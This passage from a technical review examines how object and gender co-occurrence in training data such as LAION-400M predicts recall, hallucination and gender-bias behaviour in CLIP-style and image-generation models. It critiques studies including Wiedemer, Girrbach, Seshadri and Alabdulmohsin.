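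A test item counts as a new combination if each of its objects occurs in the training data but no training pair contains all of them. Each corpus therefore has its own set of new combinations. They make up 17% to 44% of the items when the model searches for photographs, and 89% to 98% when it searches for captions. The share is so high for captions because photographs contain many background objects that captions mention only occasionally.

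The main score is Recall@10, the share of searches in which the right answer is among the model's top ten results. When searching for photographs, CLIP does about as well on new combinations as on known ones. When searching for captions, it does slightly worse on new combinations but still does well. The pattern holds for models of several designs trained on 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs, and for one trained on computer-generated images.

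These combinations may be only partly new. A photograph of a man, a dog, a surfboard and an umbrella counts as a new combination if no training pair contains all four, even if thousands of training pairs contain a man with a surfboard or a dog with an umbrella. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking at pairs of objects within an item as a next step.

Matched counts also miss many relevant images. If captions mention each visible object 30% of the time, independently of the others, only 9% of the images that show two particular objects will count as containing both. If the corpus has 20 such images, there is a 15% chance that none of them count. CLIP's image encoder may therefore have been trained on many of these "new" combinations.

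A count of zero can also be unremarkable. Two objects that each appear in 1,000 of CC-3M's image-text pairs would be expected to appear together in only 0.3 of them by chance. Two objects that appear together once in LAION-400M count as a known combination, even if a thousand shared pairs would be expected by chance. So Wiedemer and colleagues didn't really compare strongly associated objects with weakly associated ones.

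### Is the rarer object the bottleneck?

Wiedemer and colleagues also predict how well CLIP will do on a new combination from the counts of its separate objects. Their predictor is the geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of the product of their counts:

$$f_{\text{avg}}=\sqrt{f_1 f_2}$$

With counts of 1,000,000 and 100, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{100{,}000{,}000}=10{,}000$. The ordinary average would be 500,050, which hides that one object is rare. Recall rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the geometric mean, for both new and known combinations. For the best models, recall levels off as it approaches 100%.

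From this they conclude that the rarer object is the bottleneck, and in one sense the formula supports this. Adding 900 pairs with the rare object raises the geometric mean from 10,000 to about 31,600, while adding 900 with the common object raises it only to about 10,004. Collecting pictures of the rare object is therefore the better way to improve recall on this combination.

But "bottleneck" usually means that the weakest part limits the whole, whereas in a geometric mean an abundance of one object fully makes up for a shortage of the other. Two objects with 10,000 image-text pairs each also have a geometric mean of 10,000, so the formula predicts the same recall for them as for the lopsided pair of objects.

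Other rules would predict something different. Suppose CLIP handles an object with 100 pairs correctly 56% of the time, one with 10,000 pairs 72% of the time, and one with 1,000,000 pairs 88% of the time. (These are invented numbers that follow a log-linear trend.)

| Rule | 1,000,000 and 100 | 10,000 and 10,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the counts | Same | Same | 0 |
| CLIP must handle both objects, independently | 49.3% | 51.8% | 2.6 points |
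| Only the rarer object matters | 56% | 72% | 16 points |

Wiedemer and colleagues justify the geometric mean with the middle row's idea that a search engine could look for one object and then filter the results for the other. That rule is close to the geometric mean, so their data would fit either. To test for a true bottleneck, they would have to compare lopsided and balanced combinations with the same geometric mean, or check whether the smaller count alone predicts recall better. They report neither comparison. The test also uses only everyday nouns, and a corpus the size of LAION-400M probably has plenty of pictures of most of them.

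### Does the text name the company?

The studies differ in enough ways that both results can be true. Recall@10 is a looser measure than whether the single best answer is correct. If an unusual combination of objects moves the right photograph from first place to sixth, Recall@10 doesn't change. Photographs also contain only combinations that somebody came across and photographed, so pairings as unusual as a muffin on a rifle are rare.

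Neither difference is enough to explain the disagreement. Gairola and colleagues found a gap on ordinary photographs, and an older study, *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement* (Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2024), found good results on generated pictures with a single best answer. The older study combined 140 attributes, such as "wicker" and "moss covered", with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and had an image generator draw the results. People removed every picture in which the object or the attribute was wrong. The researchers then dropped every combination whose attribute and object appeared together in a caption in LAION or several other corpora, as well as pictures that closely resembled training images.

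CLIP had to choose the right combination from about 21,000. The small model trained on LAION-400M got 53.4% right, compared with 62.9% on ImageNet, which has ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes. A larger model, ViT-L/14, got 60.7%, compared with 72.7% on ImageNet. The models did impressively well on combinations that never appeared in the captions, perhaps partly because people had already removed the unclear pictures and because attributes like colours recombine more easily than objects do.

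| | Qu and Xie | Gairola and colleagues | Wiedemer and colleagues | Abbasi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Generated or edited | Photographs and generated | Photographs | Generated, checked by people |
| The text names | One object | One object | Much of the scene | Object and attribute |
| Score | Top answer | Average precision | Top ten | Top answer |
| Unusual means | Low PMI in LAION captions | Low rescaled PMI in COCO | No matched pair with all objects | No caption with both words |
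| Result | Gap of 10 to 14 points | Gap of about 10 points on photographs | Little difference | 53% to 61% correct for LAION-400M models |

The most important difference may be that the two studies with clear gaps describe a single object to the model, while the text in the other two also covers what is unusual about the picture. When CLIP compares a picture of a muffin on a rifle with "a photo of a rifle", the muffin is a distraction and might even raise the score for "bakery", but it helps CLIP match the picture to "a muffin resting on a rifle". Unusual combinations can even make retrieval easier, since hardly any other photograph will contain both objects.

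Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) offer some theoretical support for this in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*. They argue that mentioning the scene accurately in the prompt stops the scene from influencing the choice of object, while mentioning it inaccurately can add new errors.

This explanation is easy to test by giving CLIP the generated pictures again with prompts such as "a photo of a rifle with a muffin", using the same accessory in all 1,000 captions. If the 14-point gap mostly disappears, CLIP can represent unusual combinations well enough, and the gap comes from prompts that name only one of the objects. If the gap remains, the image encoder probably represents the rifle less clearly. Abbasi and colleagues' results can't settle this because their study had no matching set of familiar combinations for comparison.

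### The same scene without the object

A context effect can have causes other than a shortcut. Suppose CLIP recognises 95% of boats on water and 80% of boats on streets. It might be treating water as evidence for "boat", which would be a shortcut. Or street scenes might be busier, so that the boat contributes less to the image's vector.

Peng and colleagues offer a useful way to separate these possibilities. They split the score that an image gets for a class into three main parts (plus a remainder):

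$$\text{score}=\text{object}+\text{context}+\text{interaction}$$

For the class "boat", the boat contributes the object part of the score and the water contributes the context part. The interaction part adds to the score when the two appear together, and it is expected to be small for combinations that were rare in training. A boat on a street could therefore score lower because it loses the context part, the interaction part, or both. If the boat is missing, only the context part is left, so the test is whether CLIP still predicts "boat" for an image of water without one.

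The test needs care with CLIP, because zero-shot classification always picks one of the options it is given. If the only options are "boat" and "car", then "boat" is a reasonable answer for an empty lake. A better test would include options such as "a photo of a lake", or measure how much higher "boat" scores relative to "car" for the empty lake than for an empty street.

Peng and colleagues report that CLIP still gives scores to absent classes when an image shows only the context. This is weak evidence by itself, because almost any image has some similarity to almost any caption. Their better evidence is that CLIP became more accurate on tests with misleading backgrounds when they corrected its scores, partly by subtracting the context's estimated contribution. But they estimate that contribution from image patches that resemble none of the classes. CLIP's encoder passes information between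 patches, so a patch of water next to a boat may contain information about the boat. A photograph of water with no boat would be a cleaner test.

Neither 2025 study includes this test for CLIP. Qu and Xie never show the muffin without the rifle, and Wiedemer and colleagues measure only whether CLIP finds the right match.

### LLaVA's "yes"

One of Qu and Xie's results, on LLaVA-1.5, looks like the missing test. LLaVA-1.5 is an open model that answers questions about images by feeding a CLIP encoder's output into a language model. For each question, Qu and Xie averaged the PMI of all the word pairs in the question and correct answer taken together. For example, "Who is wearing glasses?" with the answer "woman" gives the words "wear", "glasses" and "woman".

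LLaVA with an encoder trained on LAION-400M was 15 points more accurate on high-PMI questions than on low-PMI ones, both for questions that involve reading text in the image (r = 0.70) and for open-ended questions about photographs (r = 0.62). The gap was 4 points for yes-or-no questions (r = 0.80). Larger CLIP encoders narrowed these gaps by no more than 2 points.

The pattern was nearly identical with OpenAI's encoder, with gaps of 10 and 13 points on the first two kinds of question, even though the PMIs still came from LAION. Word-pair statistics may be similar across web corpora. Another possible reason is that both versions use the same kind of language model, which can often guess that a banana is yellow without using the image. Such guesses tend to be right when words in the question and answer often occur together. Asking the same questions without the images would show how much of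 the gap comes from guessing.

For yes-or-no questions whose correct answer is "yes", Qu and Xie also computed PMI from only the words in the question. The higher the PMI, the more often LLaVA said "yes" (r = 0.77). They interpret this as a bias toward answering "yes" to familiar combinations, whatever the image shows.

The result doesn't establish this, because "yes" was always the right answer. LLaVA could be saying "yes" more often because it recognises familiar combinations better. To tell the two explanations apart, one needs questions with the true answer "no", as these invented figures show:

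| Explanation | True answer "yes": share of "yes", low PMI to high PMI | True answer "no": share of "yes", low PMI to high PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition | 80% to 90% | 20% to 10% |
| Bias towards "yes" | 80% to 90% | 20% to 30% |

Qu and Xie report only the middle column, where the figures are the same for both explanations. The right-hand column would come from running the test with the object absent, for example by asking whether a picture of an empty beach contains a surfboard. Even then, the bias could come from the language model instead of CLIP.

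### Objects that models invent

Captioning research gets closer to the missing test. Captioning models sometimes mention objects that aren't in the image, which researchers call object hallucination. A captioning model doesn't have to name a printer, so mentioning one that isn't there is a clearer mistake than choosing "printer" when forced to pick from a list.

*Symbal* (2026) looks for patterns in such mistakes. In one set of model-written captions, wrong mentions of a printer were 121 times more likely when the image contained a computer monitor, and wrong mentions of a white tablecloth were 17.2 times more likely when it contained a table. A test for shortcuts requires cases like these, where the cue is present but the object is absent. However, the error rate can be low even when the ratio is large, and some errors may come from visual resemblance, since some grey boxes next to monitors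 look like printers. *Symbal* doesn't connect these patterns with counts from training data.

Other studies do use counts, but from much smaller datasets. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) ranked COCO's objects by how often they occur with a dining table. The top 20 accounted for about 80% of the hallucinated objects in that analysis, compared with the 25% expected if hallucinations were spread evenly over the 79 other objects. But the 30 most frequent objects in COCO accounted for about 70% of all hallucinations. People and chairs are common everywhere, including around dining tables, so the raw counts don't separate a link with tables from plain frequency the way PMI would.

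*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) uses a co-occurrence score that accounts for how often each object is mentioned. Captions with hallucinations tended to have higher scores than captions without them.

Even so, an object's most frequent partner in the training set is a poor predictor of individual errors. According to *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025), only 20% of hallucinated objects in one case and 16% in another were the most frequent partner of an object the model had already mentioned. Because these figures are based on objects in the model's own text, they may reflect the language model more than anything CLIP learned from images.

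A direct test for CLIP would combine the two approaches. Researchers could count how often captions that say "printer" accompany images of monitors in LAION-400M, and do the same for thousands of other words and objects. They could then show images of monitors without printers to a model trained on that dataset.

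## Gender associations predicted from who appears with which words

Counting how often captions that say "printer" go with pictures of monitors requires finding the monitors in hundreds of millions of images. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) did the equivalent for whether people in pictures look like women or men. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, they labelled about 200 million people in the LAION-400M dataset, counted how often caption words appeared with women and with men, and compared these counts with the gender associations of CLIP models trained on the same data.

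### How software labelled 200 million people

The labels come from a chain of models:

1. An object detector, YOLO11, drew a box around each person it found. Girrbach and colleagues set it to accept doubtful cases so that it would miss few people. On two hand-labelled datasets it found 95% and 98% of the people marked there.
2. They dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because software no longer agreed reliably with people about gender in such small pictures. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.
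3. Three language models that accept images sorted 3 million of the boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear".
4. The researchers picked 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all with a unanimous label, and used most of them to fine-tune a SigLIP model. This model then labelled all 199.9 million boxes.

An image counts as female if it shows women and no men, and as male if it shows men and no women. The labels describe how people look, not how they identify, and there is no non-binary option.

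The SigLIP model was right on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing. These were mostly easy cases, though, because the three language models had agreed on only about 73% of the 3 million boxes, and most of the rest were left out of the set. The model matched human labels 95% of the time on one dataset and 90% on another, where Girrbach and colleagues suspect that about a tenth of the human labels are wrong.

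Errors of this size may matter little. If the model mislabelled 5% of women and 5% of men regardless of the caption, a word with 10% women would seem to have 14%, and a word with 90% would seem to have 86%. All the shares would move towards the middle, but their correlation with anything else would stay the same. Errors that depend on the scene are more worrying because CLIP may share them, as it may share RAM++'s errors. Both SigLIP and CLIP might, for instance, tend to label anyone in a nurse's uniform as a woman. Checking the labels of male nurses and female mechanics by hand would show how serious this is.

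For race and ethnicity, Girrbach and colleagues started from captions that mention a country or a group. They kept a box as a training example only if all three language models gave the label the caption suggested. All three did so for 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino". The resulting classifier was about 87% accurate on test boxes, and it labelled more than half of the boxes in the corpus "unclear".

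Men make up about 42% of the boxes and women 35%. White people make up about 28%, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. Only 17% of the images with people show both men and women, so a caption's words usually appear with only one gender.

The groups also appear with different words. Among images whose captions contain one of 63 crime-related words, the share of men is 57% higher than in the corpus as a whole. The share of people labelled Middle Eastern is about three times its usual level, the share of Black people is 51% higher, and the shares of White and East Asian people are both 22% lower. The captions don't necessarily call the people pictured criminals, because the word list includes "prosecution", which could describe a lawyer's job, and "battery", which could describe part of a phone. During training, CLIP can distinguish these uses from criminal ones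 only through the rest of the caption and the image.

### Taking "nurse" through the method

To measure a word's gender association in the training data, software finds every caption that contains the word, such as "nurse", and keeps those whose images show only women or only men. The word's score is the percentage of these images that show women. If 30,000 images remain for "nurse" and 24,000 show women (invented numbers), the score is 80%.

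The model side uses two sets of images, $F$ with women and $M$ with men, which need not show any nurses. For a word $c$, the model's association is

$$d(c)=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in F}\cos(x,c)-\text{mean}_{y\in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{sd}_{w\in F\cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

where $\cos(x,c)$ is the cosine similarity between image $x$ and the word. Suppose the average similarity of "nurse" is 0.23 to the images of women and 0.21 to those of men, with a standard deviation of 0.025 over all the images. Then $d$ is 0.02/0.025, or 0.8. A positive value means that the word is closer to women and a negative value that it is closer to men.

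The cue can be present here without the category, so this is similar to the test that was missing for muffins and rifles. If a woman who isn't a nurse gets a higher score for "nurse" than a man who isn't one, the model is using gender as evidence. As with the butter on the speaker, gender changes CLIP's answer only if it raises the score for "nurse" more than the scores for the other options.

Girrbach and colleagues took most of their words from a 2024 study of gender bias in online image search, which covers social roles such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". They used the 2,261 that occur at least 100 times in LAION-400M. For a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32), the percentages and the associations correlate strongly:

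| Images of women and men | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated faces (CausalFaces) | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Photographs of people (Phase) | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Photographs from LAION-400M | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The pattern holds across 12 CLIP models.

The bottom row has the best fit, but the top row is probably better evidence about gender itself. LAION photographs of women also contain things that tend to appear with women in that dataset, such as wedding dresses, and the model may have trained on the same photographs. CausalFaces varies gender separately from pose, lighting and facial expression, so its faces offer few other cues.

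### What "60–70% of gender bias" means

Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that co-occurrence linearly explains 60–70% of the models' gender bias. The percentage refers to differences between words. Without any counts, the best guess of $d$ for every word is the average. With the LAION photographs, guessing from a straight line through the data instead removes 71% of the squared error. The typical error shrinks less, to $\sqrt{0.29}\approx 0.54$ of its original size, and with the generated faces it shrinks to about 0.66.

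The 60–70% figure doesn't mean that the training data causes that share of the harm and the algorithm causes the rest. It also doesn't measure how strong the associations are, because R² would stay the same if $d$ doubled for every word or if every word moved towards men by the same amount.

The strength of the associations differs between models. *Data Matters Most* (2025) compares OpenAI's CLIP models with OpenCLIP models trained on LAION. According to Girrbach and colleagues, it found that gender skew doubled when the training data went from LAION-400M to LAION-2B. The proportions of men and women probably didn't change that much, since Girrbach and colleagues found similar proportions even in CC-12M. Counts can therefore rank words well but fail to predict a doubling in the size of the bias.

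The LAION counts could also explain a CLIP model's gender associations statistically without causing them. Stereotypes about nurses and mechanics are much the same in newspapers, job statistics and people's heads, so any of these might predict the associations fairly well. A useful control would be to predict $d$ from workforce figures first and see how much the LAION counts improve the prediction. Retraining a model on gender-balanced data would test causation more directly.

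Even so, correlations of 0.75 to 0.84 are impressive because they are for single words, not averages over many words. Gender associations are probably easier to predict than accuracy for two reasons. First, each value of $d$ averages over many images, which removes much of the noise. Second, accuracy depends on how hard a thing is to recognise, while $d$ only measures which gender the model associates more strongly with a word.

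The fit also depends on the choice of words. Girrbach and colleagues tried a second list, So-B-IT, from *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The fit was weaker for the 356 words from this list that were common enough to use. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that this is because the list contains more general words, such as adjectives, which often describe something other than a person. For example, "old" may describe the house behind a man. The list also includes words that refer to one gender by definition, such as "princess" and "delivery man". CLIP's association of "princess" with women is easy to predict and isn't a shortcut.

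Among 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, the correlation was positive but low. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the poor fit to the small number of words. Another likely reason is that nearly all the crime words lean male in both the data and the model, which leaves little variation to explain. Suppose R² is 0.64 over all words, and a subgroup has the same scatter around the line but only a third of the spread in its percentages. R² within the subgroup is then

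$$\frac{0.64/9}{0.64/9+0.36}\approx 0.16$$

The counts are equally accurate in both cases, but they are much less useful for telling one crime word from another.

### Words that lean the wrong way

Girrbach and colleagues found that cubic curves fit slightly better than straight lines, raising R² by one to three points. This is partly because the words most skewed toward men in the data have even stronger male associations in CLIP than a straight line predicts.

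Theory gives a reason to expect this. If gender were the only thing in a picture that carried information about the word "nurse", an ideal CLIP model would favour women over men by

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{nurse}|\text{woman})}{p(\text{nurse}|\text{man})}$$

This equals the log odds of a woman among the "nurse" images minus the log odds of a woman among all the single-gender images. Log odds change slowly when the share of women is near 50% and quickly when it is near 0% or 100%. They drop by 0.4 when the share falls from 50% to 40%, but by 2.5 when it falls from 11% to 1%. However, the small gain from the cubic curves suggests that most of the unexplained variation is not due to the shape of the line.

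Some words lean in the opposite direction from the data. Words that appear about equally often with women and men tend to lean male in CLIP. A simple explanation is that the test images of men are slightly closer to most words about people. This shift wouldn't affect R², but it would reverse the sign for words that are close to balanced. The surplus of men in LAION can't explain the male lean, because a word that appears with women half the time in a corpus with more men is more closely associated with women than the average word is, so an ideal model would lean female on it.

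Indirect co-occurrence could explain some of the rest. Suppose images captioned with "welder" mostly show machines, and the few people in them are evenly split between men and women. The same captions may also include "steel" and "workshop", which often appear with images of men elsewhere in the corpus. CLIP could then associate "welder" with men through these other words, and the direct count would not reflect this. Girrbach and colleagues consider indirect co-occurrence the most promising direction for improving the prediction, but they leave it to future work.

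Percentages are also noisy for rare words. A word with 100 captions may have only about 20 images that show a single gender, which gives the share of women a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

Small numbers are an even bigger problem for race. Girrbach and colleagues call their results on race inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who aren't White. The models do have strong racial associations. When Hamidieh and colleagues ranked So-B-IT's crime words by how strongly an OpenCLIP model associated them with each group, the top word for Middle Eastern people was "terrorist". This fits the surplus of Middle Eastern people in images with crime words, but one broad match doesn't show that counts can predict racial associations for individual words.

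### Do image generators exaggerate their training data?

Girrbach and colleagues also tested two early versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. For each word, they generated images until they had 100 showing one person of clear gender or reached 500 attempts. The share of women in LAION-400M predicted the share in the generated images about as well as it predicted CLIP's associations (R² of 0.64 and 0.63). These versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, so the counts come from a related corpus, not their exact training data.

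The generated shares were often more extreme than those in the data, and many words that mostly go with women in LAION still produced mostly men. It looks as though the model amplifies the bias it was trained on. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, argue that much of this comes from an unfair comparison. They measured amplification for 62 occupations as

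$$|G-50|-|T-50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training images. For "engineer", $T$ was 25% and $G$ was about 10%, so the amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 points.

Training captions often state the person's gender, but the prompts don't. Among training images of engineers, women made up 40% of those whose captions state a gender and only 10% of those whose captions don't. Compared with the training images whose captions resemble the prompt, the model didn't amplify the gender imbalance.

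The cause is that people mention what is unusual and leave out what is expected, which is also why captions about camels omit the desert. Seshadri and colleagues found that 68% of the captions for female mechanics mention gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. If, for illustration, 200 of 1,000 mechanics were women, 64 women and 560 men would have captions without a gender word. Women would then be 20% of all the mechanics, but only about 10% of those whose captions just say "mechanic".

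Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with better-matched captions:

| Training captions | Text used as the prompt | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | Short standard prompts | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | Short standard prompts | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | Short standard prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar, without gender words | Short standard prompts | 4.35 |
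| Any that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
| Those without gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

The 0.68 is less impressive than it looks because about 60% of the captions state a gender, and the model drew the stated gender 98% of the time. The 2.05 is more informative because it comes from cases where no gender was specified.

Some amplification may remain. The 4.35-point figure is an average over four prompts, whose results range from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues also excluded occupations that skewed toward one gender in the training data and the other in the generated images, where the data is the worst predictor of the model's output. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also encodes its prompts with OpenAI's CLIP text encoder, so some of its bias may come from OpenAI's unpublished data.

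The same correction might improve the predictions for CLIP. Girrbach and colleagues calculated the share of women from all captions with the word, including "female mechanic", but tested the model with the bare word. Counting only captions without gender words would match the test better. If captions state gender more often for women than for men, even in balanced roles, this could also help explain why CLIP associates balanced words more with men.

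How much a generator exaggerates bias also depends on the settings used to run it. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the settings that control how a trained model turns noise into a picture could raise or lower the bias, including in Stable Diffusion. Training data counts could not predict such a change, because the data stays the same.

Many studies measure "amplification" by comparing generated pictures with society instead of with the training data. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that women make up 48% of US scientists but appeared in only 1% to 18% of the pictures of scientists made by the Stable Diffusion models it tested. On average across occupations, women's share of the pictures was below their share of the workforce by 27 percentage points for version 1.5, 31 for SDXL and 20 for version 3 Medium. As Roos and colleagues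 point out, such comparisons can't show whether a model exaggerated its training data or copied it faithfully.

### Could pronouns replace the image labels?

Girrbach and colleagues' predictor depends on who is in each picture, so they had to label 200 million people. Inferring gender from the captions would take much less work. Hamidieh and colleagues did this for seven occupations by searching LAION-400M for captions that contain both the occupation and a gendered pronoun. Of the 18,742 such captions for "nurse", 69% had female pronouns. The figure was 72% for "maid", 44% for "assistant", 33% for "farmer" and 26% for "CEO".

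The direction of the pronoun skew in the captions matches CLIP's gender associations for words like "maid" and "CEO", but this is weak evidence that pronouns could have predicted those associations. Hamidieh and colleagues chose these occupations because they had already found that CLIP stereotypes them. In addition, their OpenCLIP model was trained on LAION-2B, while the captions came from LAION-400M.

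Pronouns can mislead, too. A pronoun count would label "The nurse who saved his life" as male and miss "Male nurse at work". Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest more generally that captions that reveal gender aren't typical of the rest. If pronouns behave like other gender words, counting them will make many occupations look more balanced than they are in captions that give only the occupation. The distortion may be smaller for pronouns, since people often write "her" for grammatical reasons and not to point out something unusual.

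Girrbach and colleagues argue that text alone is insufficient, but they don't report how well pronouns would predict the associations of the same 2,261 words. That comparison would be useful and take little work. If pronouns did nearly as well as the image labels, researchers could skip those labels for gender, but pronouns couldn't replace labels for cues such as deserts or wet sand.

Labelling only a sample of the images also saves work, but it suits only common words. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) estimates the gender, age, race and perceived emotion of the faces in a sample of 79,902 images, which is plenty for measuring the overall balance of men and women. But a word that occurs in one caption in 10,000 would appear with only about eight of these images, and some of those eight wouldn't show a person.

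## What happens when the training data is changed

Gender counts from LAION-400M predict CLIP's gender associations well, but they may not be the cause. To test for cause, researchers have to change how often things occur together, train a new model on the altered data, and check whether its behaviour changes too. (Further training on pictures with pasted accessories altered a finished model, so it says less about where the model's associations came from.)

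### Traces of cameras and compression

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied a cue that people can hardly see, the traces that the lens, exposure time, sensor and JPEG compression leave in a photograph's pixels. These traces correlate with subject matter. In the English part of Re-LAION-5B, for example, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because the photographer stands far from the players.

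They measured such links with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two sets of categories are independent and 1 when one fully determines the other:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\,c-1)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, and $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of categories of each kind. $\chi^2$ is the squared difference between the actual and expected counts, divided by the expected count and summed over all combinations. Suppose 70 of 100 football pictures and 30 of 100 land pictures come from a long lens. If subject and lens were independent, we would expect 50 pictures in each of the four combinations, so $\chi^2$ is $4\times 20^2/50=32$, and $V$ is $\sqrt{32/200}=0.4$.

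In ImageNet, the link between an image's class and its JPEG settings is weak, with a V of 0.047. Stojnić and colleagues made versions of ImageNet in which they could set it to anything from none to full:

1. They defined 22 ways of saving a JPEG, from 11 quality levels and two ways of storing colour.
2. They gave each class one of the 22 at random.
3. They saved every training image again. With probability $p$ it got its class's setting, and otherwise a random one.
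4. They trained an ordinary image classifier from scratch on each version.

Cramér's V is then roughly equal to $p$. The pictures, the classes and the number of images per class stay the same, so the experiment is unusually well controlled.

One experiment tested whether compression affects the model by classifying each test image based on the training images most similar to it, according to the model. In one run, training images of the right class had the same compression as the test image and all others had a different one. In the other run, this was reversed. The distraction score is the difference in accuracy between the two runs, so a score of zero means that compression didn't affect accuracy.

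The score rose as the correlation got stronger. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed when the correlation was weak but fell when it was strong. Accuracy rose when the test images had the same class-specific compression as the training images. So the models were using compression as evidence for the class because the two were correlated in the training data.

Models trained on data with a strong correlation between JPEG compression and class also became more sensitive to resizing, although nobody had linked resizing to the classes. They also encoded camera make better. This is a problem for forecasting, because a list of correlated pairs would have included compression but not resizing.

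The effect is much smaller in natural data than at full correlation. A classifier trained on the original ImageNet had a distraction score of 2.7 points for compression and 4.2 for resizing. Adding blurred, greyscale and recoloured images to its training data reduced these scores to 1.4 and 1.8, and lowered accuracy by about one point.

### Three subsets of LAION

The next experiment used captions and the CLIP loss. About 40 million images in Re-LAION's English part come with a record of the camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues sorted their captions into 6,238 topics by software and described each image's camera by its maker, aperture, exposure time and light sensitivity. They then chose three subsets of 6.4 million images:

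| Subset | Images chosen for each combination of camera settings | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Only those from its 40 most common topics | 0.396 |
| Baseline | A random sample | 0.255 |
| Weaker | Equal numbers from each of its topics | 0.166 |

(These values can't be compared with ImageNet's 0.047, which is for different categories.)

The distraction score comes from a test in which a model is given a photograph taken with, say, a smartphone and has to find a matching one taken with a digital camera. The wrong options are either all from smartphones or all from digital cameras, and the score is the difference in success between the two cases. Training on the stronger subset consistently raised the score, and training on the weaker subset tended to lower it. Two other network designs gave results consistent with these.

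The subsets may also differ in how varied their topics are. Keeping only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings removes unusual topics, while evening out the topics increases their share. Stojnić and colleagues report that the most common topics in the baseline are also among the most common in the other two subsets, but this is little evidence about the small topics. The models trained on the weaker subset also recognised objects best, and those trained on the stronger subset did worst. A weaker shortcut could explain this, but so could more varied pictures, and a model that recognises objects poorly may be easier to distract. Saving LAION's images with a different compression for each topic would avoid the problem, because every version would then contain the same pictures.

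Both distraction tests compare images with other images. Neither checks whether CLIP is more likely to answer "football" when a picture was taken at a long focal length, so the number of zero-shot errors these traces cause is unknown.

Captions of bird photos rarely mention exposure time, so counting concepts in captions could not have revealed this shortcut. A tagger that names objects would miss it too. Stojnić and colleagues found the correlation by counting how often caption topics occurred with particular metadata in the image files, but only about 2% of the images have such metadata.

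### Balancing men and women

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed gender associations in the data at a much larger scale. They trained more than 150 models, each on a billion image-caption pairs from Google's WebLI collection. Software labelled apparent gender and occupation twice, once from the image and once from the caption. An algorithm then dropped about 10% of the pairs so that men and women were equally common overall and in each occupation.

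In a second version, the algorithm also removed the links between gender and 42 other things that a language model suggested, such as computers, briefcases and handcuffs. This was meant to reduce indirect co-occurrence, for example between pilots and men through the machinery in cockpits.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured two kinds of bias, which responded quite differently:

- **Representation bias** is a general preference for "man" over "woman", measured on ImageNet pictures, most of which have nothing to do with gender. Balancing reduced it, and including the 42 extra things often helped further. Switching to balanced data for only the last 10% of training had a large effect.
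- **Association bias** is the difference that a person's apparent gender makes to the score for an occupation. Balancing reduced this too, but adding the 42 things made the result worse, probably because the algorithm couldn't meet so many conditions at once. The bias depended on how much of the training used balanced data, and the order made little difference.

This gradual weakening is good evidence that the training pairs cause the associations. If the associations came from somewhere else, training longer on balanced pairs shouldn't weaken them further.

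The reduction was only partial, though. In a larger test, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained SigLIP models on 10 billion examples, with and without balancing (including the 42 things). They showed each model a random man and a random woman and had it pick, for instance, the nurse. The figures below are for the occupation with the largest difference between the genders:

| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data | Reduction |
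|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

A difference of 38.8 means the model picks one gender about 69% of the time and the other 31%. After balancing, the split is still about 65 to 35.

The data could cause more than a quarter of the bias, because balancing may not have removed all of the correlation. The algorithm balanced the labels, some of which are wrong. In one of the study's examples, the image classifier labelled a sleeping male doctor as a woman. Many more than 42 things could also link gender with an occupation. Recounting the balanced data with independent labels would show how much of the correlation was removed.

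As a side effect, balancing also removed many pictures of people, and detections of "adult" fell by around 25%. In the smaller models, classification improved and retrieval got worse. Dropping pictures of people at random had the same effect, which shows that the loss of people caused this, not the balance between men and women. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues report this control only for accuracy. It would be worth repeating for bias, because a model trained on fewer pictures of people might form weaker associations with occupations even without balancing.

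In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) later applied the same filters to WebLI's 10 billion images to train a model that Google released. For one model design, representation bias fell from 35.5% in the first SigLIP to 7.3% in SigLIP 2. They also changed the training method, so the filters may not explain the whole drop.

### Earlier experiments on small datasets

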